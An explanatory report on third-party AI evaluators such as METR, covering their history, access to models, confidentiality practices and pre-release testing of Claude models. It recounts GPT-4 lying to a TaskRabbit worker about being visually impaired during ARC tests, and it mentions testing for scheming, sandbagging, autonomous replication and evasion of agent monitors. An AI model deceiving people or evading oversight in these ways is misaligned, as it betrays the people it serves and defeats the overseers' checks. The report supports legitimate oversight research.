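# Third-party AI evaluators: what METR and similar organisations produce, what access they get, and why they cannot enforce their findings

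## What third-party evaluators are and how ARC Evals became METR

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models, reviews its safety claims or examines its internal practices. A developer here is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and became independent at the end of 2023. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and several private firms do similar work.

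Almost all of this work depends on the developers' consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which each developer decides what access to give, under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. It also explains why people want outside evaluators. A developer has to judge whether its own product is too risky to sell while competing on speed and market position, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. An outsider has less reason to please the company, but usually sees far less of what goes on inside it.

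### Evaluation, red-teaming, review and audit

People in the field use "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, and even careful glossaries define them differently. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the company behind it. They define verification as checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of training compute, and use "assessment" to cover both activities. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation more narrowly, as one particular test, and an assessment as the broader judgement reached from tests, documents and interviews. So a developer that mentions an "external evaluation" may mean a single benchmark run or several weeks of work inside the company.

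The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the large developers that belong to this industry body. Internal testing, done by the developer's own staff, typically has two stages. Staff first assess what dangerous things a model can do, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can support either stage "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to judge when that is.

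The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes outside work that confirms a developer's claims from work that probes them by other means. Outsiders can confirm claims through a review, in which they criticise the developer's methods, data or reasoning without necessarily running new experiments. OpenAI used a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released for anyone to download in 2025. Its researchers had trained the model further to be harmful so that they could estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, including METR. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) recounts how the company changed the final training process in response. OpenAI also published its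 reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

Red-teaming means attacking a system as a real adversary would, to find its flaws. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the selection leaned towards people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably towards the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, the developer defines the scope of such a campaign, picks the testers, decides which models they may use and sets the format of their reports. In what OpenAI calls independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and makes its own claim about what a model can do.

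Red-teaming and independent evaluation overlap. OpenAI counted ARC's work on GPT-4 as part of its expert red-teaming, and *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists independent assessment as one purpose of hiring red-teamers. Independent evaluators also use red-teaming as a technique. In 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, received early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product to look for security holes. According to METR's *Updates*, by October 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The label "red-teaming" is therefore a poor guide to whether an evaluation is independent, and it is more useful to know who chose the question and who wrote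 the conclusion.

An audit requires more of both the auditor and the organisation being audited. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. In financial auditing, the familiar example, accounting rules exist before the auditor arrives, and the auditor sees confidential books and has professional duties to investors and the public as well as to the client. AI has little of this so far. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments often lasted only days and rarely more than a few weeks, and mostly covered models rather than whole companies. They proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers and placed the best existing practice at the lowest level.

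A regulator can set binding rules for a company and punish it for breaking them, while an evaluator can only report its findings. Regulation and evaluation can support each other, since an audit needs a standard to check against and a company needs a reason to meet that standard. Some evaluators are government bodies, but running tests for a government does not in itself give an evaluator the power to stop a release.

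### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, risks and safeguards. In the GPT-4 card, an early example, OpenAI compared the version it launched with an earlier one that had few safety measures, and discussed risks ranging from invented facts to weapons proliferation. It is called a "system" card because it covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues liken system cards to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and somebody independent ought to check.

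Outside findings usually reach the public through these cards. OpenAI includes summaries of predeployment evaluations (tests of a model before its public release) and lets some evaluators publish longer accounts of their own after reviewing them for confidentiality and accuracy. Practice varies among other developers. Brundage and colleagues found that many cards refer to third-party evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods, and that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors. Readers of such cards cannot tell how thoroughly anyone looked for problems.

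A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. For gpt-oss, the central question was whether a malicious actor could train the model to reach the framework's "High" level of capability in areas such as biology or cyberattack. A score on an outside test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the nonprofit SecureBio, is not enough to decide whether a model is fit for release. Someone has to compare the evidence with a framework's threshold, and at present the developer both sets the threshold and makes the comparison.

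METR helped to design the kind of framework against which developers now judge its findings. In September 2023, while it was still ARC Evals, it published a description of "responsible scaling policies", under which a company would strengthen its safeguards as the measured capabilities of its models grew. METR now says it prototyped this approach and many developers later built on it. Its February 2025 list of published frameworks included eight companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

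### The 2023 pilots

Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher (someone who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), left OpenAI in 2022 and started the evaluations team at ARC, which Paul Christiano led. The team, ARC Evals, described itself on its early homepage as small, largely separate from ARC's other work, and partnered with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The team focused on autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. If a model cannot do this, that is a simple, testable reason to think it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the team wanted to know how long that reasoning would hold.

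To test a model, the researchers used a program that repeatedly asked it for its next action. The model could run code on a remote server, control a browser and reason in writing. The prompt explained these tools and set a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on a server. If a proposed action was safe and legal, the team carried it out and returned the result. If it might do real harm, they simulated the outcome. An email to a phishing target, for example, went to a researcher, who replied as the target. The team then looked for the points where the model got stuck and tested whether small changes to the prompts would get it past them.

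OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4, which ARC tested on tasks such as phishing a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In an episode that became famous, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Overall, however, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication.

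Two limits on ARC's access weakened that result. ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks being tested, which might have brought out more ability. It also did not have the version OpenAI later released, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* and said ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it to judge the launched model reliably.

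The missing access mattered somewhat. The team published its first full report in August 2023, and *ARC Evals new report* (Barnes, 2023) introduced it. The launched GPT-4 had completed three more tasks than the early version. ARC Evals still thought it highly unlikely that casual users would come close to achieving autonomous replication with GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude if they could not fine-tune the models. But GPT-4 had been public for months, so a more alarming finding would have come too late to inform its launch.

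ARC Evals raised the possibility on its homepage of certifying companies that kept to voluntary safety standards. It also argued that if an AI system carries a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to build or release it cannot be left to its maker alone. But it admitted there that it had not yet completed an evaluation of any model that it would consider authoritative. On 19 September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it took the name METR as a separate nonprofit.

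### Why METR rejected the word "audit"

Some people nevertheless thought METR was an auditor. On 30 May 2024, Beth Barnes (2024) wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. She described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or research collaborations.

She gave three reasons. Non-disclosure agreements covered the work, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected the findings to inform a decision about release. METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation would need, and she quoted OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4 tests on this point. Better access alone would not have turned the pilots into oversight, because an evaluator bound by such agreements cannot warn the public, and a company can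 ignore a public warning.

Barnes described the science of evaluation as METR's first priority. METR hoped to write test protocols that a government, another third party or a company's internal team could use. It was also interested in formal third-party work, but whether it expanded in that direction would depend partly on its own hiring, on whether governments required access, and on whether companies were willing to give enough of it.

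METR's work has since grown well beyond the pilots. It lists fifteen evaluation reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and it produced twelve of them in partnership with a developer. It produced the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement, which is possible when a model is already public. METR accepts free model use from developers but no payment for this work. During 2026 it also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. But it still gives piloting "third-party evaluator arrangements" as one purpose of its evaluation reports.

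### Who evaluates frontier models

Few organisations do this work with access to non-public information, and most specialise in one kind of risk. The government institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members. The table lists some of the main evaluators, with the date of each entry's source.

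| Organisation | Type | What it tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | How much AI agents can do on their own, and whether developers could lose control of them | METR, December 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit as of January 2026 | Scheming and deception, including deliberate underperformance in tests | OpenAI, May 2026 |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, especially virology | OpenAI, November 2025 |
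| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Cyberattack skills, and whether experts can break a model's safeguards | OpenAI, May 2026 |
| US CAISI | Government | Security flaws in AI agents, among other predeployment tests | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Gray Swan | Company | Resistance to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |

For any of these organisations to make a model safer, five things have to work: access, evidence, publication, decision and enforcement. The developer must let the evaluator see enough to produce evidence that supports a conclusion. That conclusion must reach people outside the company, and someone with authority over the model must consider it when deciding what to do. If the developer disregards a serious finding, someone else must have the power to make it act.

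## What evaluators are allowed to see

An outside evaluator needs access to the model, to information about how the developer built and uses it, and to the people who work on it, as well as enough time. Developers decide each of these separately, so an evaluator can have plenty of one and hardly any of another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the options for the model, information and time, because developers, evaluators and policymakers had no common terms for them. Access to staff became a separate subject of negotiation during 2026.

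### The model

An evaluator without early access has to test the product that anyone can buy. This adds no security risk for the developer, but the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do. If the product doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous virus when asked, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or a filter blocked the answer. Limits on the number of queries may also leave too few results for sound statistics. The public is already exposed to any danger the evaluator finds, because the product has been released.

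"Black-box" access before release lets an evaluator send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but not examine its internals. The term covers different levels of access. A developer can supply only the version it plans to sell, or add a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also let the evaluator switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs for dangerous content, and share checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Testing a helpful-only model with the classifiers off gives a better idea of the most help a malicious user could get by defeating the safeguards.

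The taxonomy also counts the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before answering, as black-box access. Developers often hide it from customers. Reading it can help an evaluator tell a real failure from a refusal or deliberate underperformance, and it can contain dangerous reasoning that the answer leaves out.

Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results of black-box testing depend heavily on their skill at prompting. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. "Grey-box" access helps because it includes log-probabilities, numbers that show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or word fragment. The evaluator can add these up along the dangerous answer to calculate how likely the whole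 answer is, without waiting for it to appear.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators see some of the model's internal signals and fine-tune it on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, but ARC Evals did not have this access when it tested GPT-4. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for models that outsiders will be able to fine-tune, because the developer either publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or sells fine-tuning as a service.

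With "white-box" access, an evaluator can read and alter the model's activations, the internal values it computes while working on an input. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model towards any objective and use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. With these tools, the evaluator can look for internal signs of lying, or disturb a model that may be failing a test on purpose and see whether its score rises. The developer can provide this access without handing over the weights, either by running the evaluator's experiments on its own servers or by having the evaluator work on site. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for the methods' value came from models with public weights.

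### Information about the model and the company

The taxonomy divides non-public information into four kinds: training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Developers can share each in more or less detail. For example, a developer might say only that it excluded certain hazardous topics from the training data. If it also estimates how much hazardous material got past its filters, the evaluator can aim tests at what the model may have learned. The set-up matters because a model's performance can vary greatly with its tools and agent scaffolding (the software that lets it carry out long tasks).

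The least a developer can share about its internal test results is an attestation, a formal statement that something is true. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. METR could report this but could not check it. With full reports and transcripts, an evaluator can see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. It can also see whether the developer tested for danger only with the safeguards on, which makes a model look safer than it would be if someone broke them.

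An evaluator likewise learns much less from a list of safeguards than from their error rates and the thresholds at which filters act. An evaluator who can test the filters directly does not have to rely on the developer's figures.

Charnock and colleagues wrote about tests for dangerous capabilities, but evaluators who study whether a developer could lose control of its own AI agents also need to know how the company uses models internally and what has already gone wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this case against testing only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before then, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors every place where the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm,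 neither of which can be determined by testing the model alone. Apollo says final-checkpoint tests could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but its argument does not depend on who does the evaluating.

### People

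Employees can explain what a document leaves out and point an evaluator to records it would not have known to request. For METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the company provided existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. The documents included the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a later Anthropic report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

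Employees' statements are also hard to verify, since employees may be mistaken or may want to protect their work. OpenAI has dealt with this by limiting what Apollo may publish. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo's current work at the company. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

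The rule stops an evaluator from presenting a casual remark as a fact. But OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the most embarrassing remarks. Apollo's ability to publish those depends on finding the same information in records or experiments, which in turn depends on what else OpenAI lets it see.

### Time

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Developers have often given evaluators much less time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

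An evaluator with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious flaws, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or rerun those that broke. If the evaluator finds nothing dangerous, the model may be harmless, or there may not have been enough time to bring out its abilities. Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the evaluation, so that the version released differs from the one tested.

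More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another, but only to a limited extent. Log-probabilities, for example, save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But an evaluator with only a week cannot make much use of a thousand pages of internal documents. A full description of the training data also will not reveal a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Backdoors are much easier to find by looking inside the model.

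### Three access levels and the word "appropriate"

Signatories of the EU Code have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice (what model providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk), the state of the art (the forefront of research, governance and technology) or "more innovative" processes that go further still. Apart from the guideline on time, the Code doesn't specify what an evaluator should get under each standard. Charnock and colleagues therefore defined three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matched each to one of the standards.

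| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model | Black-box queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective and full access to classifiers |
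| Training data | Excluded sources, hazardous topics included, subjects of fine-tuning and safety training, intended behaviour | Same as AL1 | Adds detailed contents and methods of selection |
| Set-up | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Adds tool configurations and sampling settings | Adds the design of agent scaffolding |
| Internal tests | Developer's statements about its results | Adds a detailed account of methods | Adds full reports, transcripts and tests of safeguards |
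| Safeguards | List, design and measured performance | Same as AL1 | Adds classifier thresholds, safety training data and rules on employee access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk new models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

This is the researchers' reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others could read it differently. They also relied on public information about current practice, so they may have missed arrangements that developers kept private. Even AL1, the level they call the minimum under the Code, requires more access than many evaluators have had. Its 20 business days are about four times what Apollo and the UK institute got for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

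At least one developer has provided each element of AL2, but this does not necessarily mean that any evaluator has received all of them for one model. OpenAI, for example, has allowed fine-tuning on custom data. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers, with details of their design and known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach" because existing technical and legal protections can handle its risks.

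### What deeper access costs

With more access, an evaluator is less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and has enough context and repeated tests to avoid overstating one. Governments and customers also have more reason to trust the result, because the developer has less opportunity to show only its best runs.

The same tools could help a thief or a competitor. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and white-box access might allow someone to reconstruct part of the model. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators might also accidentally leak their records of how to defeat a model's safeguards, and those that work for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

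Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably control these risks. They can keep weights on their own servers, issue accounts that expire, log what the evaluator does and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Banks, drug makers and companies in other industries already take similar precautions with inspectors. Non-disclosure agreements, like those that covered METR's 2023 pilots, also protect secrets.

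More advanced tools would let an evaluator compute results from a model or dataset without seeing it, but they are not yet practical at scale. Secure enclaves, for example, require every party to be online at once, and the tools must become more efficient to handle very large computations. For now, developers have to set up most of the protections themselves, which takes staff time. The case for wider access therefore rests largely on experience in other industries.

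### How access widened

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, searched public information for cases where developers had let outsiders evaluate a model before release. He found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since, though many people in AI safety assumed it had regular early access. The only recent case he found was Google DeepMind's sharing with the UK institute, which he called minimal. He later added a case he had missed, in which independent groups tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and could turn its safety filters down or off.

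Access grew in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. This let METR study systems that might not be released for months, if ever. In the same period, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's agent monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities.

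Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to a later, longer study inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, which gave them information they could not have obtained by testing a model.

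### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive it. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It wanted outsiders to understand its systems almost as well as it did and then share their evidence and conclusions.

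EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied METR's six-member team with equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the team can use internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It also says Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

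Under these terms, an employee whom the company encourages to talk can still decline. The comparison with Anthropic's risk teams also suggests that METR will not see whatever the company withholds from those teams. Anthropic has given up any veto over publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

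Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to which those categories did not apply. The public and its representatives do not have access to the redacted material. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a parliamentary committee's request for the unredacted version and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

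Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) had already criticised that comparison in September, before the company announced the terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners home. The October terms greatly increase what METR can learn, but they do not answer this objection, because the access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

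### OpenAI's project-by-project access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee level" access on 12 September. Two months later the company signed agreements with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

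The main difference is that OpenAI grants access according to what each project needs. METR, for example, will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can query checkpoints, read records of the model's behaviour and choose its own priorities, but only within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

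A narrow project can still give evaluators deep access. METR's covers training records that outsiders rarely see. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, which is close to the white-box testing that, as of January, nobody had tried on a closed model. However, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but does not accept that it fulfils Altman's promise.

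Limits on scope matter most when evaluators need to look outside them to explain what they have found. If METR found strange behaviour that began in an earlier training run, it would need OpenAI's agreement to investigate that run. Apollo has already raised a similar problem. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the company's models can act against users.

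### The evaluator's duty to keep secrets

An evaluator with this much access becomes a target for people who want the same information, and it also has to keep its own staff from disclosing anything by accident. As of February 2026, METR sorted information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", which is open only to people on a particular project. The levels cover information about its relations with developers, its policy work and its funding, as well as about models.

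METR keeps even the name of an unreleased model's developer secret internally. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers evaluating the model can query it or read its outputs, and they work on a private copy of METR's analysis code. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about meeting titles that appear on screens outside conference rooms, and about forecasting on public prediction markets. They should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because refusing to answer about the next one would then reveal that METR has access to it.

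METR asks employees not to make sweeping comparisons between companies outside official statements, so the people who know most about unreleased models are less free to discuss them. Siloing information also means fewer colleagues can check the work.

METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, in March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's software silently disabled the login page and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets a program use a developer's models, and used it over three weeks to consume model time worth about $600,000. METR (2026) said it had not noticed sooner because its evaluations normally use enormous amounts of model time and the key had no spending limit, since the developer had provided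 the credits for free. METR's separation of sensitive from ordinary access limited the damage, because the key worked only for public models.

That separation failed in May, when a bug in METR's public website for viewing test transcripts exposed a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but somebody had included sensitive data by mistake. METR classes outputs from private models and hidden chains of thought as sensitive. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. During the same period, attackers who apparently wanted access to frontier models were probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. They had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken any private data.

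METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public websites onto separate infrastructure and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. Embedded work may reduce the security burden, because staff who use a developer's laptops in its offices have less reason to copy secrets onto METR's own systems. However, it also means they investigate the developer using the developer's own equipment.

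## Tests of a model before release and their place in the system card

Outside evaluators still do most of their work in short evaluations before a model is released. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, is a recent example of a model tested this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside testers, METR and Frontier Design. METR drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the text that went into the system card.

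### METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

If AI does much of the research and development that goes into building better AI (AI R&D), a company's models could improve faster than anyone learns to control them. METR (2026) tried to assess two claims about AI R&D at Anthropic. Claim A was that using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate it. Claim B was that AI had already dramatically accelerated it while Anthropic was developing the model.

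Tests of the model help evaluate claim A, because a model that fails at research tasks is unlikely to transform a company's research. They provide little evidence about claim B, which concerns what had already happened inside Anthropic, partly with earlier models. To judge claim B, an evaluator has to know how employees use AI and how quickly the company's models have been improving.

Anthropic gave METR API access for 10 business days, half of what the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. METR used five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. It is a small piece of real AI research, and a computer can check the result. Another was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which tests conceptual reasoning with a dataset of rated arguments.

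An agent might match human experts on the speedrun only by spending far more on experiments, so its score means little unless its cost is also known. In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed a measure that accounts for this, the "expenditure horizon". Researchers estimate how much improvement people achieve for a given budget, and how much an agent achieves when the budget includes model use and computing power. The horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

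An evaluator can rely more on what the developer tells it than on its own tests. Three weeks before Opus 5.5, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also released in a more restricted form as Fable 5.1. METR (2026) relied primarily on information from the company, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's AI R&D Intel team. METR complemented this with its own tests, again over 10 business days. They included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. An outsider can notice gaps or unusual scores in the benchmark results, but cannot easily tell whether the company ran the benchmarks well.

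In the executive summary of its *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic rated the model's AI R&D abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. It judged the model far from able to substitute for its researchers and engineers, and the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

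METR's findings could agree with Anthropic's conclusion without doing much to establish it. METR had stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR learned far more about claim B from its later study inside the company, which put the acceleration at roughly a factor of two.

In June 2026, Anthropic had similarly condensed METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5. METR wanted to quickly find a level of ability that it could be confident the model did not exceed. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find such a level. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model was probably unable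 to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident answer would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

In the card's executive summary, Anthropic wrote that the model was well below its human engineers and on the expected trend, and that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". This is accurate, but the summary does not mention that METR's tests had failed to find the model's limits.

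### How the time horizon works

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, researchers time people with relevant expertise on a range of software and reasoning tasks. They then have an AI agent attempt the same tasks and record which attempts succeed. METR's blog post of the same title explains that this works because a model is less likely to complete a task the longer it takes a human expert. In early 2025, the best models almost always completed tasks that took people less than about four minutes and seldom completed those that took more than four hours.

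Finally, the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. The logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. The curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × d)), where d = log₂(H / t)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and H is the model's horizon. d is the number of times t must double to reach H, and it is negative if the task is longer than the horizon. The slope s determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, d is zero and P is 50%.

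Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 4-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so s × d is 1.2 and the chance of success is about 77%. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is about 23%. For 80% reliability, P is 0.8, so s × d must be about 1.39 and d about 2.3 doublings. Halving 16 hours 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours.

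The 80% horizon is often more useful than the 50% horizon for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and it can be much shorter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These figures imply a slope of about 0.4, flatter than in the example.

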